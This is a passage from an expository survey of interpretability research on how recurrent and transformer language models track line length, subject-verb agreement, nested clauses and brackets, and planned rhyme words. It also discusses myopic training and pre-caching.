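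When the researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The closing marks therefore hold a target length, much as Haiku's newlines hold the line width. In both models, attention heads compare the current position with the target by aligning two curves. The study is not fully independent, since two of its three authors also worked on the Haiku paper.

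Two papers presented at ICML give mixed evidence on how general the curves are. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari studied a small transformer trained on lines of one width and found that the counting curve emerged at about the same time as accurate line breaking. Ablating the count had no effect early in training and did increasing harm as the curve formed. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three open models. They found similar curves when a single token determined the value, but more complicated or incoherent patterns when the model had to combine several positions. The Haiku result doesn't fit this division well, because counting characters also requires combining many positions.

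### The 2015 cell and the Haiku mechanism

The LSTM and Haiku both learned to track position in a line from next-token prediction alone, although their inputs don't label characters or tokens with their position. The similarity may not go much further. The LSTM only had to handle the line width of the book it was trained on, and nobody tested its position-tracking cell on lines of a different width. Haiku has to infer the line width of each new document, and it separately represents the number of characters so far in the line, the line width and the number of characters remaining.

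The LSTM also has to carry its position forward in its cell from one character to the next, so an error at one character can affect the rest of the line. Haiku recomputes the count at every token by attending back to the newline and the tokens since. A miscount at one token need not affect the next, but the model depends on finding the right starting point, which is why "@@" can make it miscount.

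An LSTM has to keep track of its position throughout a line to use it at the end, just as it has to keep track of a subject's number until the verb. Haiku could in principle compute its position only when the line is nearly full. It may do so at every token because it applies the same weights everywhere, which is one of the explanations Rofin and colleagues give for seemingly useless features. A mid-line count is therefore weaker evidence in Haiku than in an LSTM that the model is storing the count for later.

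The other main difference concerns the next word. After "also called", Haiku breaks the line because of a word it will write only after the newline. Karpathy and colleagues did not test whether their LSTM also took the next word into account. One could test this by training a character LSTM on text of several widths, then comparing the probability it gives to a line break before a long word and before a short one, with the same number of characters left in the line. Both words would have to be easy to predict, because the LSTM in their study often failed to guess how a new word would begin.

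Haiku's use of "aluminum" meets the strongest of the three definitions of anticipation, because the model represents specific upcoming content. The model uses the word immediately to decide whether the next token should be a newline, and "aluminum" would be the obvious next token if the line had room for it, so this is not pre-caching in Wu and colleagues' sense. The anticipation extends only one word ahead, far less than in the rhyme planning that Anthropic researchers have reported in the same model.

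## How transformers handle agreement and open clauses

To predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a transformer could copy the grammatical number of "keys" into its vectors at the words in between, much as an LSTM has to carry it. It could also leave the number at "keys" and retrieve it by attention when it predicts the verb. Both methods would produce "are", so measuring accuracy can't show which one the model uses. Researchers have to find where in the sentence the model holds the number and test how changing it there affects the predicted verb.

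Researchers usually look for the activations that carry the subject's number by copying activations from one run to another. They run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and on "The keys to the cabinet", then copy some activations from the second run into the first. If the model now prefers "are", the copied activations carried the number.

### Single neurons in GPT-2

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, did this one neuron at a time, mainly in five sizes of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. They first measured the effect of switching the subject between singular and plural. When the verb came straight after the subject, the switch changed the odds between the two verb forms by a factor of 1,000 to 5,000, depending on model size. A model that made the right form roughly 30 to 70 times as likely as the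 wrong one, for both singular and plural subjects, would produce a change of this size.

A phrase with another noun before the verb reduced the effect, but adverbs, as in "The father openly and deliberately avoids", increased it. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that adverbs signal that a verb is coming, which makes both verb forms more probable but raises the probability of the correct one more.

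In the neuron swaps, the neurons' influence grew steadily towards the top layers when the verb came straight after its subject. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the influence peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. The paper concludes that GPT-2 has separate mechanisms for adjacent and separated verbs. This resembles the division between short-range and long-range units in the LSTM. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) also found that neurons encode short- and long-range agreement differently.

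These results are now mostly of historical interest. They are grouped by layer rather than by word, so they can't show whether information about grammatical number stays at the subject. Finlayson and colleagues also tried the same swaps on attention heads, where one would expect to see an effect if GPT-2 uses attention to retrieve the number, but they got no consistent result. Later studies found heads that retrieve number this way in other models.

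### From the subject noun to the verb

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on sentences that begin like "The executive that embarrassed". They swapped the model's vectors at each word and layer. In the early layers, only the swap at the subject noun changed the verb. In the middle layers, "that" and "embarrassed" also held some information about the subject's number. At layer 13, this information reached the last word before the verb, mainly through a single attention head.

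Each transformer layer also contains an MLP, a block of neurons that processes the vector at each position separately. One neuron in the layer-13 MLP responds to this head's output. Its value is positive for plural subjects, raising the scores of "are" and "were", and negative for singular subjects, raising the scores of "is" and "has".

The head encodes number along one direction in its output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction in English sentences and used it to edit the head's output at the last word of Spanish ones. Adding the direction made the model choose a plural Spanish verb after a singular subject, and subtracting it did the reverse. The most likely words other than verbs stayed mostly the same. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B have similar heads, but in Gemma 2 2B the edit fully reversed the choice only for plural subjects.

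An edit at the last word shows how the model uses the number once it has arrived. For the earlier part of the route, the most detailed study is Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They traced agreement in Pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers, on sentences like "The key to the cabinet", and reduced the main route to 18 neurons and one attention head:

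1. Ten neurons at the subject noun strengthen the number signal.
2. A head in layer 13 brings the signal to the last word before the verb.
3. Eight neurons at that last word convert it into a preference for one verb form, although some of them push the wrong way.

The ten neurons respond strongly to plural nouns, but no more to singular nouns than to words that aren't nouns. So Pythia-1b seems to mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, as the Italian LSTMs did.

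To measure how much of the behaviour this route explains, Yao and colleagues took the logarithm of the odds of the right verb form over the wrong one. It averaged 3.48, so if the logarithm is natural, the right form was about 32 times as likely. They then gave all the parts of the circuit the activations they would have had with a subject of the other number. The average fell to −2.29, so the model now preferred the wrong form by a factor of about ten. Changing the subject itself would have moved it to −3.48, which gives the circuit a score of

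(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83 per cent.

Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages, which contain no information about the particular subject, removed 78 per cent of the preference. The head alone accounted for about two thirds by either measure, and a single direction in its 256-dimensional output had the same effect as the whole head.

The circuit worked about as well across relative clauses and on 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia. It failed when the researchers added an adverb at the end, so it is not the whole agreement mechanism, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. They point to a second, weaker head and to neurons at the preposition that also carry number.

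### What the words in between hold

These studies support the idea that transformers retrieve grammatical number when they need it more than the idea that they carry it along from word to word. In both models, one attention head moves most of the number information to the last word late in the computation.

But the words between the subject and the main verb also carry a signal of the subject's number. The signal at "that" in Gemma is easy to explain, because a verb often follows "that" and has to agree with the subject ("the executives that embarrass"). The number therefore helps predict the next word, which makes it a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' sense. The signal at the preposition in Pythia-1b is harder to explain this way. After "The keys to", the next word can't be the main verb, so the number is little help in predicting it.

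It is also unclear which words the main head reads. In Gemma, it attends broadly over the sentence, while a less influential head in layer 17 concentrates on the subject noun. The main head may therefore collect copies of the grammatical number from several words. Yao and colleagues swapped the entire output of the head they studied, so their scores don't show whether the number came directly from the subject or through a word in between, such as the preposition.

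*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence for a relay. The study broke the activations of Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, into features of the kind used in the Haiku study. It found two pathways for sentence openings like "The athlete that the managers like". In one, features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verb forms in general. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of phrases and relative clauses help move the subject's number to the end of the relative clause, where the main verb is due.

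Like the LSTM's number units, the second pathway relies on a signal about sentence structure, but here the signal seems to help determine where the number information goes. The comparison is loose, because Marks and colleagues' circuit has only 86 parts and reproduces about a fifth of the model's preference. They kept it small so they could interpret every feature by hand. Larger circuits, still with fewer than 100 features and error terms on average, explained most of the behaviour.

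*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examines English verbs, which change form in the present tense only for the third person singular. In those contexts, the models' processing of English became markedly more similar to their processing of languages that conjugate throughout. This suggests that the models perform additional processing when a verb needs an ending. The subject determines whether the ending is needed, so this processing could begin at the subject or only at the verb.

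A more decisive test would swap the vectors only at the words between subject and verb, in every layer, leaving the subject and the last word unchanged. The verb should change if the words in between relay the subject's number, and stay the same if the model gets the number directly from the subject. The layer-by-layer swaps in Gemma are a partial version of this test, and they suggest that the relay contributes to some extent in that model.

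### A circuit that moves during training

The route in Pythia-1b changed during training. Yao and colleagues examined saved versions of the model from throughout its 143,000 training steps. After 512 steps, it still always preferred singular verbs. By step 2,000, it got both members of 99 per cent of test pairs right, and two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important, although accuracy had hardly changed. The final model was slightly less accurate than the one at step 2,000, at 94.8 per cent, and all its errors involved a noun of the other number between subject and verb.

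Ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m followed a similar course. By the end of each run, a few heads handled most of the agreement processing, but the top three were never the same three as at step 2,000. A head's position is therefore a poor guide to how the model processes agreement. Across runs, a few late heads transfer information about grammatical number to the verb.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious when interpreting lists of circuit components. It extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models, using sentences whose nouns varied in frequency. The circuits kept about 90 per cent or more of the models' accuracy on average but differed in structure. Circuits from different samples of the same kind of sentence differed about as much as circuits from different kinds of sentence, so much of the variation was noise from the extraction method.

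### Two subjects at once

The Italian LSTM failed on long nested sentences, apparently because it lacked the units to store a second grammatical number. A transformer has a vector for each subject, so it shouldn't have this problem. Lakretz and colleagues tested this in 2022 on four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of RoBERTa, a transformer that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. They used the English LSTM for comparison.

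On short nested sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are", the transformers made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds". The largest GPT-2 was nearly perfect on the outer verb, "are", too, while the LSTM got it wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. The researchers then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". The table shows the results for the inner verb when its subject differed in number from both other nouns.

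| Beginning of the sentence | LSTM | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys that the man near the cabinets | below chance | below chance | below chance |
| The key that the men near the cabinet | below chance | not below chance | below chance |

All the GPT-2 models failed in the same place but stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though it is further from its subject. The explanation for the LSTM can't apply to them, because the vector at "man" is still available when the model predicts "holds". Attention must be giving too little weight to the right noun or too much to the others.

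The later work on Gemma suggests how this could happen. Suppose that a head spreads its attention over the three nouns with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that plural counts as +1 and singular as −1. For "keys … man … cabinets", the sum is

0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = +0.2,

which favours a plural verb, although the correct noun has the largest weight. For "key … men … cabinet", the sum is −0.2, which is also wrong. A general preference for the plural worth +0.3 would correct the second case and make the first one worse. This matches the GPT-2 results, and Finlayson and colleagues had found that GPT-2 does better with plural subjects in every structure they tried.

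The extra phrase may also make GPT-2 use a different mechanism. Finlayson and colleagues found one pattern of neuron effects when the verb directly followed its subject and another when the two were separated. In the short sentences, "holds" directly follows "man", but adding "near the cabinet" separates them. Both explanations are conjectures. Lakretz and colleagues measured only the output, and the attention head that suggested the first explanation belongs to a different model and handled sentences with a single present-tense verb to predict.

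The researchers also tested two Italian transformers, but these failed even on the outer verb of the short sentences, where the Italian LSTM did better than chance. The transformers appeared to have had too little training for a useful comparison.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its failures don't show what much larger models can do. A more recent test of nesting, *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), measures comprehension instead of agreement. It asked six models 9,720 questions about 360 sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with up to six levels of complexity. Half the sentences described plausible events and half described implausible ones with the same syntax. Accuracy fell as complexity increased, and the gap between plausible and implausible sentences widened. Models trained to reason in writing before answering did better, but in their reasoning they still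 sometimes favoured the plausible event over the one the syntax described.

Nesting thus remained difficult for models in 2025. But a model could predict every verb form correctly and still mix up who chased whom, or it could answer correctly by working through the sentence after reading it. The 2025 results therefore neither confirm nor overturn the GPT-2 results.

### Brackets without a stack

Theory supports the view that storage is not the problem. Hewitt and colleagues showed that a recurrent state needs about m × log₂ k bits to handle nested brackets of k types with a maximum depth of m. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) proves that a two-layer transformer can generate the same strings using memory of the order of log k for each token in each layer, regardless of m. With four bracket types and a maximum depth of five,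 a recurrent state must hold at least ten bits, while each vector in the transformer needs only a small multiple of two bits.

The saving is possible because the model can look up the earlier opening brackets. To determine which bracket must close next, it needs to know how many are open and which bracket most recently raised the count to that number. In "([]", for example, one bracket is still open. The last bracket that raised the count to one was "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")". Attention to all the earlier brackets can provide the count, and a second round of attention can find the matching bracket.

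After "([", the transformer can ignore the round bracket until the square one has closed, which a recurrent network can't do. The transformer's current vector needs no information about the round bracket, because the model can fetch it later from an earlier vector. The transformer does not use less memory in total, because it keeps a vector for every token in the string.

A related proof covers recognition, or deciding whether a finished string is correctly nested. The transformer in the proof uses idealised attention that selects a single position, and it needs one more layer than the maximum nesting depth. In experiments, trained transformers were almost perfect on strings longer than those in training, and the researchers confirmed the transformers' memory advantage over recurrent networks.

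An earlier study shows that training doesn't always find such a solution. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained transformers on nested brackets with and without a special symbol at the start of each string. With two types of bracket, the version without the symbol failed completely on long strings, and the version with it reached 58.8 per cent accuracy. The symbol may help by giving the model somewhere to attend when no bracket is open. The version with the symbol did about as well as LSTMs, and its attention patterns were compatible with a stack.

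The proofs show that attention can find the right item when simple counting is enough to determine the structure. This is a separate problem from working out the structure of an English sentence, such as recognizing that "man", not "cabinets", is the subject of "holds".

### Where a subordinate clause ends

The LSTM experiments on clauses and garden paths measured surprisal, so they could not show what the network represented. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, examined the internals of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B at the point where a garden-path sentence is still ambiguous.

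The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes the bill what the politician signed, or with "was", which makes the bill the subject of the main clause. Pythia-70M gave the comma a higher probability. When Hanna and Mueller replaced "signed" with "arrived", which can't take an object, the difference shrank to almost nothing, but the comma remained more likely. Adding a comma after the verb made "was" more likely. After "The guitarist knew the song", the model gave a higher probability to "was", which treats "the song" as the start of a new clause, than to a full stop.

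They then looked for the features behind these choices. Most were in the early layers and responded to single words, such as "the". In the upper layers, they found features that respond to subjects, objects and places where a subordinate clause could end. The last kind comes close to an expectation, because it is active at "bill" before the text shows whether the clause ends there, and it makes the comma that would follow such an ending more likely.

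To test whether the model uses these features, Hanna and Mueller changed them in the middle of the sentence. At "signed", they switched the end-of-clause features on. At "bill", they switched the subject features on and the object and end-of-clause features off. The model then preferred "was". The opposite kind of edit made it treat "the song" as an object, and changing the same number of random features had no effect. They made all the changes to a sentence together, so the result doesn't show whether the edit at "signed", the one relevant to carrying information forward, would have affected the later prediction by itself.

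Features for both readings were usually active at once. A probe trained to detect the grammatical relation between the verb and the final noun also gave some probability to each reading. For the LSTMs, the size of the garden-path effect was only indirect evidence that a model keeps both readings open. Active features are more direct evidence, although they don't show that the model treats the readings as alternatives.

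People misled by a garden-path sentence often keep part of the wrong interpretation. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled". Gemma answered 71 to 83 per cent correctly, but it hardly used the features that had guided its predictions during the sentence, and the features it used instead had little to do with syntax. The syntactic features therefore seem to help Gemma predict upcoming words more than they help it use the sentence's meaning later.

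The features they examined explain only part of the model's behaviour. On a scale where 1 means that the selected features reproduce the model's preference exactly, the features scored 0.20 for sentences like "knew the song" and 3.48 for those like "signed the bill", so other important features were missing in both cases. The design also doesn't test whether the model represents the need for a main clause, which the LSTM tests measured. A comma and "was" can both follow "bill" and lead to a main clause, so comparing them shows how the model determines where the subordinate clause ends. Comparing the comma with a full stop, and tracing the difference back to "After", would show whether the model represents the need for a main clause and whether it carries that information forward or retrieves it later.

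### Recurrent models with modern training

Comparisons between LSTMs and transformers confound architecture with other differences. GPT-2 is larger than the English LSTM and learned from far more text, so its better results on short nested sentences may not come from attention. The bracket experiments avoid this problem because both kinds of network can learn from the same artificial strings, but they don't require the network to identify a subject.

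Newer recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV would allow a fairer comparison. They keep a state of fixed size, as an LSTM does, but developers can train them at a scale closer to that of transformers. A search of preprints found no study that tests either model on subject-verb agreement as researchers have tested LSTMs and transformers. An informative experiment would be to train a recurrent model and a transformer of the same size on the same text, then test both on the long nested sentences. If only the recurrent model failed on the inner verb, its fixed-size state would be the likely cause. If both failed, the training text would more probably be the cause, because such sentences are rare in it.

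## Whether models prepare information for later words

In Pythia-1b, neurons at the preposition "to" in "The keys to the cabinet" carry some information about the subject's number, although a verb can't come next. The model may have learned to compute this information to help predict the later verb, or it may be a by-product of learning to predict each next word. Swapping and ablating activations shows what a trained model uses, but not why training produced it. To find out, researchers have worked out which prediction errors shape which computations, and have trained models with some of those errors blocked.

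### Which losses train which positions

A transformer applies the same weights at every position. Wu and colleagues treat them as separate copies, so that θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i. If Lⱼ is the loss on the prediction made at position j, the training gradient is a double sum:

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ

There are no terms with j smaller than i, because a computation can't affect a prediction the model has already made. For "The keys to the cabinet are", leaving aside the first word, the terms are:

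| Computation at | Loss on "to" | Loss on "the" | Loss on "cabinet" | Loss on "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | next word | later word | later word | later word |
| to | | next word | later word | later word |
| the | | | next word | later word |
| cabinet | | | | next word |

Only the term for "keys" and "are" could train a model to mark "keys" as plural to help predict the verb. Myopic training drops the six "later word" terms and keeps the four "next word" terms.

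A myopic model can still use attention to read from earlier positions. In the version by Wu and colleagues, the loss on "are" also trains the weights that turn the vector at "keys" into a key and a value. Training doesn't propagate the error back past that vector, so the model can learn to look for grammatical number at "keys", but the loss on the verb can't change what the model computed there.

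A myopically trained model can use breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues measure how much pre-caching helps by comparing this model's loss with an ordinary model's, and they call the difference the myopia gap.

### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues devised a task that a small model can hardly do without pre-caching, to test whether ordinary training can produce it. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. The correct output is x when the switch is off and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions when it is on.

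Each answer is the sum of the sines of ten earlier inputs, so it never includes the sine of the current input, x. A two-layer transformer still performs best if it computes the sine of x in its first layer, because the second layer can then add up ten precomputed sines at later positions. Otherwise, the model has to gather ten raw numbers at a later position and compute all ten sines at once, which is much harder for a model of this size.

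The table shows the loss, divided by how often the switch is on. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| Switch on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of positions | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| Always | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models learned the task and the myopic ones mostly failed. The ordinary model learned to compute the sines even when the switch was on at only 1 per cent of positions, which left a 90 per cent chance that no later position would need a given sine. Linear probes could recover the sine of the current number after the first layer. The probes can't have computed it, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation.

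### Language models trained without later losses

Natural text rewards this kind of preparation much less, at least in small models. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap was 0.12. If the losses use natural logarithms, the ordinary model assigned the correct token about 13 per cent more probability on average (geometric mean). Access to earlier positions reduced the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so about 94 per cent of the benefit of context remained without pre-caching. The myopic model did slightly better at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation for the next token, but did worse than the ordinary model as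 the context grew.

Another model received its past vectors from the ordinary GPT-2 and learned only to predict the next token from them. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Preparing for later tokens therefore makes GPT-2 only slightly less accurate on the current one.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters with both methods, and the gap increased with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. The models had already been trained normally, so the experiment measures what they lost when fine-tuning stopped rewarding pre-caching, not what they would have learned without it. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiment did not test for preparation over longer distances.

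An average loss is also weak evidence about syntax. Kuncoro and colleagues had found that LSTMs that predicted text almost equally well overall could differ greatly in how well they handled agreement. A gap of 0.12 could come from a small benefit on every token or a large one on the few verbs that follow an attractor.

Rofin and colleagues studied syntactic features directly. They trained tiny four-layer transformers on children's stories written by GPT-4, then trained probes to read each word's part of speech and its grammatical role, such as subject. The probes did about as well on myopic models as on ordinary ones. The researchers also retrained the ordinary models from the same starting point on the same data, measuring at every step how far each part of the gradient moved a feature towards its final form. Errors on the next token contributed more to the syntactic features than errors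 on later tokens did. In the middle layers, errors on later tokens contributed more to a feature that tracks a token's position in the story.

They conclude that a model can learn simple syntax without pre-caching. But the features they tested describe words the model has just read, and a word's part of speech already helps predict the next word. They did not test whether a myopic model can track an unfinished clause or carry a subject's number past an attractor.

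In these tiny models the myopia gap was 0.76 (a loss of 3.29 against 2.53), six times that of GPT-2, which doesn't fit a simple rule that pre-caching grows with size. The text and the amount of training differed, and the method may have differed too. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the error after the model has computed the keys and values of earlier positions, whereas Wu and colleagues block it just before. Rofin and colleagues' method, as described, also keeps those errors from training the key and value weights, which could make it harder for the model to learn what to look up. Some of the larger gap may therefore not come from preparation.

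### Features that matter later and features that reveal later words

Rofin and colleagues add a component to the analysis that myopic training leaves in place. For a feature at a given position and layer, they divide the gradient into three parts:

- **Direct:** errors on the next token that pass back through the vector at that position and layer.
- **Pre-cached:** errors on later tokens that pass back through the same vector.
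- **Shared:** errors that bypass this vector but still change it, because the model uses the same weights everywhere.

Two toy tasks show how these parts differ. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens, and the model then has to output either the most common token so far or the token that most often followed "A". For the second task, the model has to mark each token that comes right after an "A", which doesn't help it predict the next random token. Myopic models did well on the first task but reached only 76 per cent accuracy on the second, because sharing can't create a feature that doesn't help predict the next token at any position.

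Retraining a large model to measure the three parts would be too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues instead estimated the balance between direct and pre-cached influence from the finished model. They removed one feature at one token and measured how much the model's predictions changed over the following text:

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

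Suppose removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and later predictions by a total of 0.1, on a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Q is then 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. A feature with a high Q mainly affects later predictions, so the researchers consider it more likely to be pre-cached.

They scored 14,565 features from one layer. Automatic descriptions suggest what each feature responds to. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, as expected, since "An" mostly constrains the next word. A feature for control flow and code structure scored 3,308, and one for colons and other punctuation scored 757. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes than in the middle. The high scores for code make sense if the model has to keep track of blocks and definitions that it will need many tokens later, but the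 descriptions are too vague to show that any of these features tracks an open bracket.

The researchers then tested whether features with a high Q also help predict which words are coming. They trained linear maps on the model's current state to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and measured how much each feature's direction overlapped with the directions the maps used. This overlap correlated negatively with Q at every distance, meaning that features that mainly serve later predictions contributed less to lookahead than features that serve the next prediction.

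This supports the breadcrumbs explanation of lookahead. A probe that can guess a word three tokens ahead is probably relying on information such as the topic and the current phrase, which the model also needs for the next token. Gemma 2 may still prepare some information for later words. A feature meaning "a main clause is still due" could matter greatly for later predictions without favouring any particular word, and a map trained to predict the word might hardly use it. Q also measures only what a feature does in the finished model, so a feature that arose because of losses on later tokens would get a low score if it had since become useful for the next token as well.

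### How far ahead the information extends

Probes and Q scores both examine one position at a time. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's processing of a whole prompt reveals about its states at later tokens. The researchers used a separate network to compress the activations over the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, and did the same for the final state at each token the model then generated. They then measured the mutual information between codes, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other.

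On text from an artificial grammar, the information was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. It lasted longer in path finding, where the prompt listed the connections in a random network of numbered points and the model had to write a route from point 1 to point 2. When the route had two intermediate points, the activations over the prompt contained more information about the second than about the first, possibly because the model worked backwards from the goal.

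Each network had two correct routes and one decoy, with no intermediate points in common. For short routes, the prompt activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route that the model did not take as with the decoy. For longer routes, the ratio was 1.45 and the model's accuracy fell from 92 to 60 per cent. Training the models to predict several tokens at once did not consistently change these results.

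Mutual information can't separate preparation from storage, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat it as a direct measure of planning. In path finding, the prompt nearly determines the answer, so even a model that had only stored the connections would have activations that carry information about later points. The grammar text allows many continuations, and each randomly chosen token makes the rest harder to predict from the prompt, so the information would fade however well the model prepared. An average over all tokens could also miss a single long-lasting requirement, such as the need for a plural verb.

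### A rhyme word chosen before the line

A model writing poetry can plan a particular word that has not yet appeared in the text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the newline, before Haiku wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

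The researchers tested whether these features influenced the line. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", Haiku wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changes the construction as well as the rhyming word. When they added a feature for "green", Haiku ended the line with "green", although that doesn't rhyme. In 25 other poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the newline made Haiku end the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, the same change at any other token had no effect. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

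This meets the strongest definition of anticipation, and over a longer distance than in line breaking, where Haiku used only the next word. Memory of "grab it" can supply the rhyme but not the word "rabbit", and replacing that word changed the words leading up to it. The feature may still be a breadcrumb, because the planned ending may affect how the model begins the line. In that case, "rabbit" already helps predict the first word after the newline.

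In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for another rhyme. They then scaled the difference up slightly and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly. The words before the rhyme changed too. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B towards words like "light", it replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light".

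For the open models, however, the effect may come from memory. If a model retrieves the rhyme from the last word of the first line whenever it needs it, changing the vector at that word changes what it retrieves, even without a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that most open models, including Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, keep relying on that word throughout the second line. Their vectors at the newline contain information about the rhyme, but the models don't seem to depend on it.

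A stricter definition of planning requires a representation to cause a particular later word and also shape the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applied this definition to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the models that planned, features for a word such as "accountant" caused the model to write "an" instead of "a". This ability increased with size. In couplets, the models often identified the rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The later word also directly affects the next token when a model ends a line because "aluminum" won't fit.

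### What the gradient implies for recurrent networks

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Rofin and colleagues studied recurrent networks, so what follows is an inference from how researchers trained those networks. Elman's procedure sends no error back through the copied context, just as myopic training in a transformer sends no error from later words back to earlier positions. The loss on a later word therefore could not reach back to an earlier step and shape what his network retained there.

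Later losses could still affect earlier steps indirectly, because the network uses the same weights at every step. An error at the verb changes the weights used at earlier words too, and the change might happen to preserve the subject's number there or might equally destroy it, because the adjustment is based only on what helps at the verb.

Myopic training should also harm a recurrent network more than a transformer. A myopic transformer can still use the vector at "keys" when it processes later words, and loses only the training signal to compute extra features there. A recurrent network also loses any direct training signal to carry the noun's grammatical number through "to" and "the". The small gap in GPT-2 therefore doesn't show how much an LSTM depends on errors from later words.

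Researchers usually train LSTMs with truncated backpropagation through time, in which the error passes back through a fixed window of steps. *Character-level Recurrent Neural Networks in Practice* (2018) gives an example in which the error passes back three steps after every two new inputs. In the table for "The keys to the cabinet are", a longer window restores more of the "later word" terms. Elman's procedure has a window of one step, and Karpathy and colleagues used a window of 100 characters.

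According to *On Training Recurrent Networks with Truncated Backpropagation Through Time in Speech Recognition* (2018), truncation is justified if the shortened chains are long enough for the network to learn the function it needs. For language models, the length required may depend on which function one measures. *A Study on Neural Network Language Modeling* (2017) cites earlier work that found five steps enough, at least for a small collection of text. Five steps would let an error at "are" reach "keys", but not a subject ten words back. A model trained with five steps could still predict text well overall, since few verbs are that far from their subjects.

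With a long enough training window, an LSTM can learn to store information specifically for later. The number units in the English LSTM seem to have developed this way, because they hold the subject's number at "the", where it hardly affects the next word. But we can't tell from the finished network which prediction errors shaped them. They might have developed on short gaps between subject and verb, where the number is useful almost at once, and then worked over longer gaps because the network uses the same weights at every word.

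### Testing it by changing the window

One could test this by training several LSTMs that differ only in how many words back errors travel, say 1, 5, 20 and 50. All would start from the same weights, train on the same text in the same order, and carry their states forward without interruption, so each would have access to the same past. For the one-word window, the experimenter would have to stop errors from travelling back through both the hidden state and the memory cells.

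The test sentences would put 2 to 15 words between subject and verb, including an attractor. If the one-word LSTM also developed long-range number units, next-word losses and shared weights would be enough to explain them. If such units appeared only with longer windows, errors from later words must have helped to create them. The five-word LSTM's accuracy on longer gaps would show how far a rule learned on short dependencies generalizes. Shorter windows would probably also worsen the networks' predictions in general, so the comparison should use networks with similar perplexity, even if some need more training.

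A narrower version of the experiment would block only the error from the verb, just before it passes back from "cabinet" to "the". If the number units then failed to develop, we could conclude that the loss on the verb normally trains them. This version would avoid damaging the rest of the network's memory, but the experimenter would need to mark the verbs in the training text.

The embedded Reber grammar would provide a cleaner check because its designer controls whether the first letter helps predict the letters in the middle of the string. Like the Elman networks, an LSTM with a one-step window should retain the first letter more reliably when the probabilities of the middle letters depend on it. With a window longer than the string, the LSTM should retain the first letter whether or not they do.

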